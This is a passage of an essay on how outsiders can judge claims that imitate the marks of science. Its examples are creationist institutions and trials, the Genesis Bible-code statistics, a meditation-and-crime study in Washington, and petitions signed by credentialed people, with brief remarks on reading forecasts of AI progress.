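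Warnings and reassurances about AI often rely on other markers, such as a stated probability or a careful "could". None of the experiments described here tested how readers respond to these in a forecast. Readers might take "10%" as a calculation or a guess, and "could" as honesty or evasion. Results for bar charts and brain scans are a poor guide to which reading is more common, especially since even charts and chemical formulas, which Tal and Wansink treated as similar, may affect readers differently.

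Even a small effect on each reader could matter for how a claim spreads. Suppose a claim starts out in two equally common versions, one with a graph and one without, and people pass on the version with the graph 5% more often. After 50 rounds of retelling, that version would be about 11 times as common as the other. The selection process that Blancke and colleagues describe could favour scientific-looking claims in this way. But the calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same in every round, and none of these experiments followed a claim through even one retelling.

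## Creation science and intelligent design as copies of scientific institutions

American creationists spent decades copying the institutions that give scientific claims their standing, including a research society, a graduate school and several journals. They began after 1961, when the theologian John Whitcomb and the engineer Henry Morris published *The Genesis Flood*, which attributed the earth's rock layers to Noah's flood instead of millions of years of slow change. *The Anti-Creationist Conspiracy?* (Trollinger and Trollinger) describes a huge response to the book among evangelical Christians, who wanted support for their beliefs from the kind of science that was then sending rockets into space.

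### A society, an institute and a degree

The Creation Research Society, founded in 1963, required members to have the equivalent of a master's degree in a recognised scientific field. According to Judge William Overton (1982), in *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed*, applicants also had to affirm that Genesis was "historically and scientifically true in all of the original autographs" (the original manuscripts). The degree requirement resembles that of any learned society, but the pledge fixed in advance what members could conclude. A geologist who decided from his own research that the earth was old could no longer honestly make it. By Goldman's quotient, the members' agreement on the earth's age is therefore no evidence of it, because they would all give the same answer whether the earth was young or old.

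The Institute for Creation Research (ICR), which traces its founding to 1970, became the leading publisher of creationist material and ran a graduate school in California. In 2007 it moved its headquarters to Dallas, and the school needed permission from Texas to keep awarding a master's degree in science education. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas later described what happened in its decision in *Institute for Creation Research Graduate School v. Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board*.

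Texas judges such schools in 24 areas, including finances, governance, library and curriculum. It first sent three reviewers with experience in higher education. The state said none of them had a background in science education, which ICR disputed. The reviewers called the degree "plausible" and compared it to one from a smaller regional university. An advisory council recommended conditional approval. The state's commissioner of higher education, Raymund Paredes, thought nobody had properly examined the science, so he had scientists and science educators read the course materials.

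The four who read the full revised application recommended refusal. Several courses used textbooks typical of a first-year undergraduate class. One course objective was to interpret ancient climates "in accordance with a young-earth age model", and ICR required teachers to be committed to young-earth creationism. The state's staff concluded that the school met every standard except the one for curriculum. The board refused permission in April 2008. The vote was unanimous, according to *A legal defeat for the ICR* by the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for the teaching of evolution.

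So the school passed on almost everything that a visitor without scientific training could inspect, but failed when people who taught the subject read the syllabuses. This is only one case, and ICR sued, claiming that the board had discriminated against its viewpoint. The court ruled for the state in 2010. On that claim, it considered whether the refusal was rationally connected to a legitimate aim, a test that strongly favours governments, and whether hostility to religious viewpoints had motivated the refusal. Neither question required the court to assess the courses itself, so the syllabuses are better evidence about the school than the ruling.

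Texas regulates degrees because employers and the public use them to judge competence. The federal court quoted an 1890 Vermont decision on what would happen if any three men could hand out doctorates. The Vermont judges recalled a French minister who threatened to create so many dukes that it would be no honour to be one and a disgrace not to be. Similarly, a diploma no longer distinguishes Spence's applicants when they all have one. ICR conceded defeat that September and turned to a degree in Christian education, which it could offer without claiming to train science teachers.

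### Journals with a fixed conclusion

ICR also announced a peer-reviewed journal, the *International Journal for Creation Research*. Reason's *The Sincerest Form of Flattery* reproduced its criteria for judging papers. Reviewers were to ask the usual questions about originality and importance, but also whether a paper assumed a young earth and was faithful to Scripture. A paper that did not assume a young earth had to offer constructive criticism and a possible young-earth alternative. The editor could reject papers that were not in ICR's best interests.

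Answers in Genesis, the organisation behind the Creation Museum in Kentucky, launched the *Answers Research Journal* in 2008. Its reviewers are creationist researchers, scientists and theologians. Trollinger and Trollinger found that almost all of the 2018 volume's authors came from fundamentalist colleges, creationist organisations or Answers in Genesis itself. One article was about the grammar of Hebrew genitives and the translation of the first verse of Genesis.

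Creationist journals would not publish a paper showing that the earth is old, so an outsider can learn nothing about the earth's age from their peer review. Their reviewers can still catch a wrong calculation or a misread Hebrew noun. Reviewers at every specialist journal share some assumptions, but a chemist can build a reputation by showing that other chemists are wrong about something important.

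### The Arkansas trial

Court decisions influenced what creationists copied from science. In 1968 the US Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas ban on teaching evolution because the ban had a religious purpose. Attie, Sober and colleagues describe in *Defending science education against intelligent design* how opponents of evolution then began to present creationism as an alternative scientific explanation and adopt scientific jargon. In 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring "balanced treatment" of "creation-science" and "evolution-science". It was the first equal-time law to rule out references to religion, according to Christianity Today's *Creationists Lose in Arkansas*.

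The law came almost word for word from a model bill by Paul Ellwanger, a respiratory therapist in South Carolina. In letters that came out at the trial, he advised supporters to keep religion out of their campaign and to choose leaders who were not ministers. He also admitted that he did not think creation qualified as a scientific theory. Ellwanger was sincere about his religion and saw the campaign as a battle between God and anti-God forces. But he knew that the scientific label did not fit, so this was not the unplanned imitation that Blancke and colleagues describe.

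Overton struck the law down after a trial that showed him how little science there was in creation science. A school district had asked Marianne Wilson, its head of science curriculum, to prepare a guide to the subject, and she and a committee of teachers had read nearly all of the creationist literature. She found religious references throughout, and the committee unanimously concluded that creationism was religion. Even the state's witness Chandra Wickramasinghe, who thought that life had arrived on comets, said that "no rational scientist" would explain the earth's geology by a worldwide flood.

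Overton also listed what he considered the essential characteristics of science: it is guided by natural law, explains by reference to natural law, is testable, reaches tentative conclusions, and is falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence would count against it. He found that creation science failed because a sudden creation from nothing depends on supernatural intervention and because creationists began with Genesis and looked for evidence to support it. Morris had written that divine revelation was the "sole source of true information" for anyone who wished to know about creation.

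The philosopher Larry Laudan welcomed the result but objected to the list. *Creationism on Trial*, a later essay about the case, reports his argument that creationists make plenty of testable claims, such as that the earth is a few thousand years old, and that the proper complaint is that scientists have tested these claims and found them false. He also argued that creationists were not wholly rigid, since they had revised their views over the century, and that ordinary scientists hold on to some core ideas too. His last objection was that scientists often establish that something happens long before they find a law to explain it.

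Laudan also showed how easily someone could fake the markers on Overton's list. A creationist need only promise to give up his views if somebody finds a living species intermediate between humans and apes. The promise makes his position falsifiable and nominally tentative, but he will almost certainly never have to keep it. It is therefore much easier to make a claim falsifiable than to test it and accept the results.

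*Creationism on Trial* defends Overton by reading his list as a description of good scientific practice instead of a definition of science. It also notes that the law's religious purpose alone would have been enough to strike it down. That seems right, and it means the legal victory depended much less on the philosophy than people on both sides supposed. R. G. A. Dolby, in the journal *Zygon*, agreed that such criteria do not force a clear decision on creation science. He suggested the more specific charge that its proponents committed a "pious fraud" by failing to admit in political battles how tentative their science was.

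The next generation of creationists used Laudan's objection. In *The Use and Abuse of Philosophy of Science* (1994), the intelligent design advocate Stephen Meyer used it to argue that nobody can draw the line between science and non-science that their critics rely on. Pennock was still answering that argument in *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?* (2009).

### From "creation" to "intelligent design"

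Creationists lost in Arkansas, but the trial greatly increased their visibility and stimulated them to more intense activity, according to *Effects of the 1981 Arkansas Trial on the Creationist Movement* (Frair, 1998), a creationist's account. The legal strategy ended in 1987, when the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Edwards v. Aguillard* that a similar Louisiana law unconstitutionally endorsed religion.

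At the time, a Christian publisher was preparing a biology textbook called *Of Pandas and People*. Early drafts defined "creation" as various forms of life beginning abruptly through an intelligent agency, with features such as fins and feathers already in place. After the 1987 ruling, the authors replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words, and the same definition appeared with "intelligent design" in place of "creation". One draft contains the botched substitution "cdesign proponentsists".

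The intelligent design movement's main institution was the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle that collected scientists' signatures for "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism". Its leaked "Wedge" document set out a plan to defeat scientific materialism and replace it with a science in keeping with Christian belief. The plan began with scientific research and writing, followed by publicity and then cultural confrontation. Attie and colleagues put the institute's income at over $4 million a year in 2006, but wrote that the research step had "evidently been skipped".

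The drafts show that changing the vocabulary required no new finding, so an outsider who took the new name for a new scientific theory would have been mistaken. Neither the drafts nor the plan shows that life was not designed, since people with religious motives can be right about biology.

The drafts and the plan both became evidence in a 2005 trial. Eleven parents had sued the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, for requiring teachers to tell biology students about intelligent design and direct them to *Of Pandas and People*. Judge John Jones wrote that the arguments for design might be true, but that intelligent design was not science because it allowed supernatural causes, treated any problem for evolution as support for design, and made attacks on evolution that scientists had refuted. He also considered the movement's research record. Its best-known scientist, the biochemist Michael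 Behe, admitted under oath that no peer-reviewed article used experiments or calculations to give a detailed account of how any biological system had been designed. The ruling has legal force only in the Middle District of Pennsylvania (Education Week, 2005), and no appeals court reviewed it.

### A very small number

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher associated with the Discovery Institute, contributed the most mathematical part of the imitation. In *The Design Inference* (1998) he calculated how many events the universe could have contained. He allowed 10^80 elementary particles, each changing state up to 10^45 times a second for 10^25 seconds, over 20 million times the universe's present age.

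10^80 × 10^45 × 10^25 = 10^150

Dembski rules out chance when something matches a pattern that someone could have specified independently and has a probability below 1 in 10^150. This is reasonable and even cautious for a process with known probabilities.

Suppose someone tosses 500 coins at once. The probability that all land heads is about 1 in 3 × 10^150, just beyond Dembski's bound. But if she leaves the heads on the table and re-tosses only the tails each round, she will have 500 heads after about ten rounds on average. Someone who sees only the final row of heads cannot apply the bound without knowing which procedure she used.

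Natural selection resembles the second procedure because it keeps changes that help, though it has no target and most changes do not help. To use the bound against evolution, Dembski would need the probability of the structure under mutation, selection and everything else biologists propose. His method requires him to eliminate every relevant chance hypothesis. But for the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail some bacteria swim with, he calculated the probability of its parts coming together at random, which no biologist thinks happened. Biologists cannot calculate the evolutionary probability either, and argue instead from fossils, related genes and simpler working systems.

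Overton had heard a version of this argument in 1981, when the state's witnesses calculated that life was almost unimaginably unlikely to arise from a chance combination of chemicals. He accepted that such figures might be impressive evidence against chance combination, but they did not support a worldwide flood or a young earth. A likelihood ratio also requires the probability of the same evidence if a designer were responsible. The Dover witnesses declined to say anything about the designer's identity or methods that would make it possible to estimate that probability.

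To rule out gradual evolution, Dembski relied on Behe's idea of irreducible complexity. Behe argued that some systems stop working if they lose any one part, so natural selection could not have built them step by step. In the coin example, no head would be worth keeping until all 500 were in place. This is a scientific argument that biologists could test. At the Dover trial, the biologist Kenneth Miller showed that whales and dolphins clot their blood without one of the parts in Behe's system, and puffer fish without three. A subset of the flagellum's parts resembles a working system that bacteria use to secrete proteins, so an earlier version need not have been a motor. Behe had acknowledged in 2001 that his definition was about removing parts from a finished system, whereas evolution has to bring them together. He had hoped to repair this defect but had not done so four years later.

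### The complaint about closed journals

Creationists explain their absence from mainstream journals by saying that editors are biased and never give them a fair hearing. This could be true. Attie and colleagues searched the PubMed database and found no scholarship by intelligent design scientists, but they would have found none whether editors were rejecting good papers or nobody was writing them.

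Submissions are better evidence. Some of the state's witnesses in Arkansas called the scientific community closed-minded about creationism, but none produced an article that a journal had rejected. Overton thought it inconceivable that so many independent scientists could censor new ideas so effectively. Some creationists may never have submitted anything because they expected rejection, so the lack of rejected articles isn't conclusive. But a movement about to defend itself in court had good reason to collect rejection letters.

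Editors were evidently willing to print creationists' data and models. In the 1970s, Robert Gentry published reports in the scientific literature of tiny radiation haloes in granite. Creationists cite the haloes as evidence for a young earth, but scientists treated them as a minor mystery. Behe and David Snoke published a computer simulation of protein evolution in 2004. Their paper did not mention intelligent design or irreducible complexity, and Behe agreed at the trial that a more realistic population size might favour evolution.

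Also in 2004, Stephen Meyer published an article arguing openly for design in the *Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington*. He reviewed work on the origin of major animal groups and concluded that only intelligence could explain the new biological information they required. The society's council soon disowned the paper, complaining that the editor, Richard Sternberg, had handled the review without an associate editor. Sternberg replied that three qualified biologists had reviewed it. The backlash is the best evidence for the creationists' complaint, since other editors could see how publishing such a paper might hurt them. The article's publication also means that Jones went slightly too far when he wrote of a "complete absence" of peer-reviewed publications. But Meyer reported no experiment, so Behe's narrower admission still holds.

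Exclusion cannot explain the content of journals the movement runs itself. Supporters of intelligent design founded one, *BIO-Complexity*, in 2010, and it has published some laboratory work. Ann Gauger and Douglas Axe reported there in 2011 that it would probably take at least seven mutations for one bacterial enzyme to do a related enzyme's job. They tried to measure something, which most creationist writing does not do. But their study, like irreducible complexity, tests a proposed limit on evolution and makes no prediction about what a designer would do.

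The institutions have lasted much longer than their legal strategy. ICR opened a museum in Dallas in 2019, and the *Answers Research Journal* reached its eighteenth volume in 2025. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled on a case about a football coach who prayed on the field, and abandoned the test of religious purpose and effect that Overton had applied. Lawyers would have to argue the next creationism case differently, but neither the legal change nor the institutions' survival gives biologists a new reason to accept design.

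### Results that other people could use

After decades of work, the movement had societies, journals and people with doctorates, but it had not produced a finding that biologists who rejected its conclusions needed for their own work. Scientists often use results from rivals they dislike because those results help them solve a problem. An outsider who doesn't understand the biology can still check whether anyone outside the movement uses its findings for anything except rebutting them.

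Scott Minnich, a microbiologist who testified for intelligent design at Dover, did ordinary scientific research. He told the court that scientists were investigating whether the flagellum had evolved from the secretion system, the secretion system from the flagellum, or both from a common ancestor. He called this "a legitimate scientific inquiry" and was working on it himself. None of the research involved intelligent design. Minnich and Behe had proposed testing design by seeing whether bacteria in a laboratory could evolve a flagellum, but at the time of the trial nobody, including them, had tried it.

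## Religious claims that passed peer review and statistical tests

Creationists mostly published in creationist journals. Supporters of two other religious claims published in ordinary scientific journals, and both groups took precautions that creationists had not. One group tested its method on a new set of names at a statistician's request. The other announced its prediction in advance and let a board of outsiders watch.

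### Rabbis in the Book of Genesis

*Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, 1994) reported that the names of famous rabbis are hidden in Genesis close to the dates of their birth and death, although the rabbis lived long after the book was written. The peer-reviewed journal *Statistical Science* published the paper. An equidistant letter sequence is a word spelled by letters at regular intervals. In "clean it", for example, every third letter spells "cat". A word of k letters can start at any position n and use the letters at n, n + d, n + 2d and so on, up to n + (k − 1)d, where d is called the skip. A negative skip spells the word backwards.

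Any long text contains such words. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) wrote the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, around a cylinder with 158 letters to a turn and found "mail" and "bombs" close together. Witztum and his co-authors accepted that chance produces examples like this, but claimed that related words in Genesis were closer together than chance would explain.

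To test this, they took 32 rabbis from an encyclopedia and paired each man's names, nicknames and acronyms with the day and month of his birth or death, which can be written entirely in letters in Hebrew. They scored each pair's closeness by comparing the evenly spaced spellings with up to 124 slightly uneven ones, in which each of the last three gaps could be up to two letters too long or too short. The best possible score, 1/125, meant the even spellings were closer together than any of the uneven ones.

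They then used a permutation test to decide whether the scores as a whole were surprisingly good. A computer shuffles the dates among the rabbis and works out the overall closeness again. If the text doesn't connect the names with the dates, the true matching should usually do no better than a typical shuffle. Witztum and colleagues ran a million shuffles on four versions of the overall measure. On the most favourable version, only about four shuffles in a million did as well as the true matching. They had given themselves four chances of a good result, so they multiplied by four, which makes 16 in a million, or 1 in 62,500. (They rounded the probability to 0.00002 in their abstract, and McKay and colleagues quote 1 in 60,000.)

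These 32 rabbis were a second sample. The team had already circulated results for 34 rabbis who were more prominent when Persi Diaconis, a statistician at Harvard, asked for "a fresh experiment on fresh famous people". By then the team had written down much of its method, so it could not freely adjust the method to suit the new names. The journal's editor, Robert Kass, wrote that "our referees were baffled" and offered the paper to readers as a "challenging puzzle".

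Other people treated the paper's publication as an endorsement. The Spokesman-Review quoted a psychiatrist who thought that, if nobody found a flaw in the method, the author of Genesis was not human. The newspaper also reported that the researchers had selected 300 word pairs at random, although someone had chosen the names. A bestselling book reprinted the whole paper in 1997. Two years later, the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (1999) explained that the editors had not intended to give the work a stamp of scientific approval.

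### The choice of names

A famous rabbi may have a dozen names, just as John F. Kennedy is also called Jack Kennedy and JFK. Witztum and colleagues used far fewer than half of the available names. They wrote that S. Z. Havlin, a professor of bibliography, had prepared the list from a computer search of a database of rabbinical literature. But McKay and colleagues found that the list omitted many names in the database and included some that were not in it. Havlin later certified that he had prepared the lists on his own. He also said he had relied partly on scholarly intuition and might decide differently here and there if he did it again.

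The team's main measure multiplied the scores together, so a few names with very small scores could change the result enormously. When McKay and colleagues removed the four rabbis who contributed most, the result went from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One name out of 102 alone accounted for a factor of 10.

In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*, Bar-Natan and McKay (1997) used this freedom to alter the list of names. They kept 83, deleted 20 and added 29, often just replacing one valid spelling with another. They ran the test on the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, cut to the length of Genesis. The rabbis' names now matched their dates at a significance level of one in a million, while the same list produced nothing interesting in Genesis. A biblical scholar who compared the two lists saw "no essential difference" in quality, and a rabbi called them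 "equally appalling".

Witztum replied that the original lists had followed rules and that the *War and Peace* list broke them. McKay and colleagues answered that Havlin first set out most of these rules nine or ten years after the lists were made, and that the original lists broke them too. Because the rules were written down so late, readers cannot tell whether they guided the choices or were found afterwards to justify them.

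The *War and Peace* list proves that someone could get such a result by choosing names, but not that anyone did so for Genesis. McKay and colleagues looked for signs of this by changing other details of the experiment one at a time, such as the spelling of a month or the formula for distance. If Genesis contained a code, these changes should have strengthened the result about as often as they weakened it, but nearly all of them weakened it. For example, the Genesis researchers had written dates in three of eight regular Hebrew forms, and on two of the four measures of success this was the best of all 255 possible combinations. McKay and colleagues call the pattern "tuning" and decline to speculate about its cause. They point out that choosing names to suit one formula would make other formulas look worse, even if nobody had tried those other formulas.

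McKay and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment with names that neither side had chosen. Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history who had not seen the original list, used his own judgement to write down names for the same 32 rabbis. On the most favourable measure, 23% of shuffles did as well as the true matching. For 26 previously untested rabbis, 40% did. Emanuel then compiled a third list, following the practices of the team's first one, and the result was 25%. He revised this list after McKay and colleagues pointed out some differences in style, and the overall probability fell to 6.6%. That is closer to an interesting result, but it is still about 4,000 times weaker than the original and came after the experimenters had intervened.

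Surviving fragments of Genesis among the Dead Sea Scrolls differ from the modern text by between one letter in 1,200 and one in 20. Even the lowest rate would mean about 65 differences over the whole book. McKay and colleagues found that deleting 50 letters at random was enough to destroy the Bible code result, so a code in the original would probably not have survived the copying.

### Meditation and crime in Washington

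In the summer of 1993, about 4,000 people gathered in Washington, D.C., to reduce violent crime by meditating. They practised Transcendental Meditation (TM), a technique popularised by the Indian guru Maharishi Mahesh Yogi. The movement usually presents TM as a technique and not a religion, but its claim about crime relies heavily on metaphysics. According to Truth About TM's *Critics & Rebuttals*, all people are connected through a "unified field", and a large enough group of meditators makes the society around it more orderly. The meditators do not have to think about crime. In a discussion for the Institute of Noetic Sciences (2020), one participant said that meditators are taught, if anything, to mind their own business.

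The experiment had several safeguards that an outsider would want. Hagelin, Rainforth and colleagues, in *Reduced Violent Crime in Washington, DC from the Maharishi Effect*, describe a 27-member review board of sociologists, criminologists, civic leaders, and police and city representatives, who approved the research plan in advance and monitored the experiment. This resembles what scientists now call preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. The crime figures came from the police, and the peer-reviewed journal *Social Indicators Research* published the results in 1999.

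Accounts differ on how precise the prediction was. Nexus Illuminati's *Transcendental Meditation Experiment Arrests Crime* (2011), a blog repost of a favourable report, puts the predicted fall at over 20%. Hagelin and colleagues say only that they expected violent crime to "drop significantly". Predicting a fall of over 20% would have been much bolder, but a 2011 repost is poor evidence that anyone did so in 1993.

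The headline result was a 23.3% fall in homicides, rapes and assaults, with a probability of less than 2 in a billion that it was due to chance. This was the maximum fall, reached in the final week, when the group was largest. Robberies did not fall significantly, and the maximum fall in violent crime including robbery was 15.6%. Maharishi International University's *Maharishi Effect* nevertheless gives 23.3% as the fall in "violent crimes". Five years before the journal article, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that researchers from the movement had announced an 18% fall at a news conference where they asked Los Angeles to fund a permanent group of meditators.

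All of these figures come from a time-series model, which estimates the crime to expect each week from earlier weeks and the temperature. The researchers used one because violent crime usually rises in hot weather. They then tested whether the size of the group explained the difference between the estimate and the actual count. Suppose a city has 100 assaults a week in May and the model predicts 130 a week in July. If July also has 100 a week, the estimated fall is 23%, though there are as many assaults as before. If the model had predicted only 110, the fall would be 9%. Adjusting for the season is proper, but the result is only as reliable as the estimate of what would have happened without the meditators.

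Critics concentrated on the murders. Washington had 467 homicides in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington Is No Longer U.S. Murder Capital*, or about nine a week. In *Voodoo Science*, the physicist Robert Park ridiculed the project for claiming success while so many people were being killed. Maxwell Rainforth, one of the researchers, replied that they had always acknowledged that the murder rate did not drop. He wrote that homicides made up only 3% of the city's violent crime and ran at about ten a week before, during and after the project, except for one 36-hour period in which ten people died.

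Rainforth had a point about the small numbers. When a city averages ten murders a week, chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about three in either direction, while a 23% fall would lower it by only about two. The homicide count is therefore weak evidence against the study, but it does show that the combined figure for homicides, rapes and assaults mostly reflected assaults.

The baseline is a more serious problem, because Rainforth compared a five-year average with a single year. He argued that the baseline was clear, since violent crime had followed temperature closely from 1988 to 1992 and dropped visibly below the temperature curve only when the group was near its full size. But averaging smooths out fluctuations, so almost any single year will stray further from the curve than a five-year average.

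Hagelin and colleagues also reported no significant fall in the same weeks of the previous five years, and reported that police staffing did not explain the 1993 result, which held up under other versions of the model. The comparison with earlier years is the most useful of these checks, but six summers are too few to support odds like 2 in a billion. If meditation did nothing and every year was equally likely to have the biggest fall, 1993 would have it one time in six. The odds also depended heavily on the model. When the researchers used data back to 1988, the estimated fall was slightly larger, at 24.6%, but the probability of getting it by chance rose about 15,000-fold, to 3 in 100,000.

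The meditation group grew from 800 to 4,000 over the two months, according to Maharishi International University's *Maharishi Effect Principal Research Findings*. Anything else that pushed crime further below the model's estimate as the summer went on would therefore have looked like an effect of meditation. The researchers compared Washington with neighbouring cities partly to rule this out. But the movement's own formula says a group needs to be only as large as the square root of 1% of the population it affects. About 76 people would be enough for Washington, and 4,000 would be enough for 1.6 billion people. If the formula is right, the neighbouring cities should have become calmer too, so they were not a proper comparison.

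Philip Schrodt had raised a related objection to the movement's earlier study of war in Lebanon. He thought that such flexible time-series models were likely to produce significant correlations by chance, and that the researchers should have tested them on days when no special group had met. Truth About TM reproduces the researchers' reply. The effect was significant in all 14 versions of the model they tried, and it disappeared when they shuffled the daily group sizes into random order, which is evidence that their software did not find effects everywhere. But a shuffled series no longer rises and falls gradually, so the test cannot show whether some other gradual change happened to coincide with the real changes in group size.

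Crooked Timber's *The Logic of Yogic Discovery* argues that mainstream scientists dismiss work like this for social rather than scientific reasons. This is probably partly true, since ridicule takes less work than reanalysis, and nobody seems to have examined the Washington study as thoroughly as McKay and colleagues examined the Bible codes. However, journals have continued to publish the movement's research. Truth About TM counts 51 studies, and *Published Research on the Maharishi Effect* lists new ones from 2022 and 2023. David Orme-Johnson and Kenneth Cavanaugh both worked on the Washington study and on two of the 2022 studies. Goldman's warning about followers applies here, because another paper by the same people adds much less evidence than a successful replication by someone who expected it to fail.

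### Where the safeguards stopped

The tiny probabilities in these papers are easy to misread. The figure of 1 in 62,500 is the chance of so good a result if Genesis contains no code and nobody's choices favoured success. Suppose, for illustration, that a team with this much freedom over names has a 1% chance of producing a favourable list, whether it means to or not. Such results would then occur at least 1% of the time without any code, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a code could not exceed 100, however small the reported probability. In the Washington study, the figure of 2 in a billion likewise assumes that the model left out nothing else that mattered.

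Peer review was poorly suited to finding this kind of problem. The referees could check whether the calculation followed from the list of names, but to find out what result a different list would give, they would have had to compile one, which requires a historian of rabbinical literature and a lot of time. Referees hardly ever re-collect the data.

Preregistration restricts only the choices it covers, and only if somebody enforces it. Diaconis described in writing the shuffling test he wanted for the Bible codes and believed everyone had agreed to it. According to McKay and colleagues, the team ran a different test and he did not notice. The test he had described gives results hundreds of times weaker. The team also refused his request for a third sample. In Washington, the board's approval would have settled the baseline only if the plan had specified the exact model, the crimes to combine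 and the weeks to report. Hagelin and colleagues do not claim in their summary that it did. On 30 July, the last day of the project, the Institute of Science, Technology and Public Policy (1993), which Hagelin directed, wrote to the president of Chile about the project's "exceptional success" and said its purpose was to "prove the effectiveness" of group meditation. People who have already announced success should not decide how much crime there would have been without the meditation.

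An outsider can make that decision. For the Bible codes, that meant asking Emanuel to write the list. For meditation, a criminologist with no stake in the result could publish a week-by-week forecast before the meditators arrived, and someone could draw the dates of the gathering by lot. The researchers in the Lebanon study said that randomisation was impractical and that it might be unconscionable to withhold meditation when lives were at stake. Randomisation is difficult in practice because thousands of people have to book time off work. The ethical objection is weaker, because a gathering that costs $5 million can happen only occasionally, so most weeks will go without one however the organisers choose the dates.

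The same question about who makes the choices applies to forecasts of AI progress, where the person who builds the model usually also chooses its structure. A reader who can't judge those choices can still ask whether anyone who expected a different answer had the chance to make them.

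## Statements signed by credentialed people

A movement with no experiments to show can still write a short statement, invite people with degrees to sign it and publish the names. If the names are genuine, readers learn that some qualified people were willing to sign, but not what share of qualified people agree, because nobody has counted those who refused, ignored the invitation or never received one. To estimate that share, a reader would need to know how many people were eligible, how the organisers chose whom to ask, and how many signers know the subject.

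### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small non-profit organisation, began collecting signatures against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Signers agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these emissions would cause catastrophic heating in the foreseeable future. The organisers relaunched the petition in 2007 and eventually collected 31,487 signatures, including 9,029 from people with PhDs. They claimed that any consensus among American scientists was against the idea of human-caused warming.

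Anyone in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant science could sign the OISM petition, and signers vouched for their own qualifications. According to Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project*, about 10.6 million people had earned such degrees since the 1970–71 academic year.

31,487 ÷ 10,600,000 ≈ 0.3%

Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate change denial, asks what all the other scientists think. The petition doesn't show this, because people who did not sign may have disagreed with it, thrown it away or never seen it. If only 1% of those graduates, or 106,000 people, shared the petition's view, then 30% of those who agreed signed. If half of the graduates shared it, only 0.6% of those who agreed signed. The total fits either case, so the low percentage doesn't prove that the view was rare, but 31,487 names are far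 too few to prove that it was common.

Few of the signers were specialists. DeSmog's *The 30,000 Global Warming Petition is Easily-Debunked Propaganda* (2009) cites the petition's own website, which listed 39 signers in climatology, 113 in atmospheric science and 341 in meteorology, together 1.6% of the total. According to the breakdown Snopes quotes, a bachelor's degree or equivalent was the highest qualification of about 40% of signers. Studies of climate scientists, summarised by Skeptical Science, have found around 97% agreement on human-caused warming.

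The organisers also imitated the look of a journal by sending out the petition with a manuscript in almost the same format as papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In April 1998 the academy announced that it had nothing to do with the petition and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) tested the petition's effect on readers. Telling people about the 97% figure raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but showing them the petition afterwards erased the gain. People kept some of the gain if the researchers first warned them that certain groups use misleading tactics, and kept more if the warning also explained what was wrong with the petition, including how few signers had a background in climate science. The researchers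 measured these effects within a single session, so they may not last, but readers do seem able to use information about who signed when given it.

### Doubts about Darwin and scientists named Steve

The Discovery Institute's "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" began in 2001 as an advertisement signed by about 100 people. The institute wanted to contradict spokespeople for a public television series, who had said that evolution had the support of "virtually every reputable scientist in the world". The signers said they were sceptical that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life, and called for careful examination of the evidence.

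A biologist could agree with much of the statement. The Panda's Thumb's *Project Steve and the Appeal to Authority* notes that almost any scientist would accept it if it said that mutation and selection could not "fully" account for life's complexity. Biologists recognise other causes of evolution, such as genetic drift, in which genes become more or less common by chance. The statement also doesn't mention whether species share ancestors. People who accepted nearly all of evolutionary biology could therefore sign it alongside people who believed in a young earth, and readers could not tell them apart from the list of names.

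The Discovery Institute's advertisement *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* listed signers "by doctoral degree or current position", which let the institute pick the more impressive description. It listed William Dembski by his mathematics doctorate from the University of Chicago instead of his position at the institute. Science Creative Quarterly's *Project Steve* found another signer, Leonard Loose, listed under the University of Leeds, which he had left in 1935.

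The Discovery Institute's petition dissenting from Darwinism had 1,043 names by 2019, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The Discovery Institute's "Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" not so scientific* (2019). People with doctorates in engineering or computer science could also sign. People rarely remove their names from a petition, so it can keep growing even while the view it expresses becomes less common. A longer list is therefore weak evidence that a "growing number of scientists" doubt evolution, as supporters of creationism and intelligent design often claim.

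In 2003 the National Center for Science Education answered with a parody called Project Steve. It collected signatures in support of evolution, but only from scientists named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, in honour of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. The text was much harder to misread than the institute's, since signers agreed that there was "no serious scientific doubt that evolution occurred". About 1% of Americans have such a name, so each Steve stands for roughly 100 scientists. When Project Steve had 889 signers and the Discovery Institute had about 750, Science Creative Quarterly estimated the dissenters' share like this:

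750 ÷ (88,900 + 750) ≈ 0.8%

The joke gives a rough estimate of a denominator that would otherwise take years to collect. Scientists of Gould's generation were mostly men, so Steves may be more common among scientists than in the population, and each would then stand for fewer than 100 scientists. But the center recruited many Steves by word of mouth and must have missed plenty of others.

Counting Steves on both sides avoids the multiplication by 100. In 2004 The Panda's Thumb found 431 on the center's list and nine on all the creationist lists it checked, so dissenters were 2% of the Steves it counted. None of the nine was a biologist. In December 2007 Science Creative Quarterly searched for biological degrees and found them for 18% of the Discovery Institute's signers and 27% of the center's Steves. The search probably missed many biologists, since The Panda's Thumb had earlier reported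 that about two-thirds of the center's Steves were biologists, but it used the same terms for both lists.

Dembski replied that nobody had questioned what most scientists thought. He wrote that the interesting question was whether any serious scientists rejected the standard view, and that the institute's list proved some did. That is a fair use of the list, which included the biochemist Michael Behe and the microbiologist Scott Minnich. But the advertisement was supposed to refute a claim about "virtually every" scientist, and a few hundred names out of many thousands cannot refute it.

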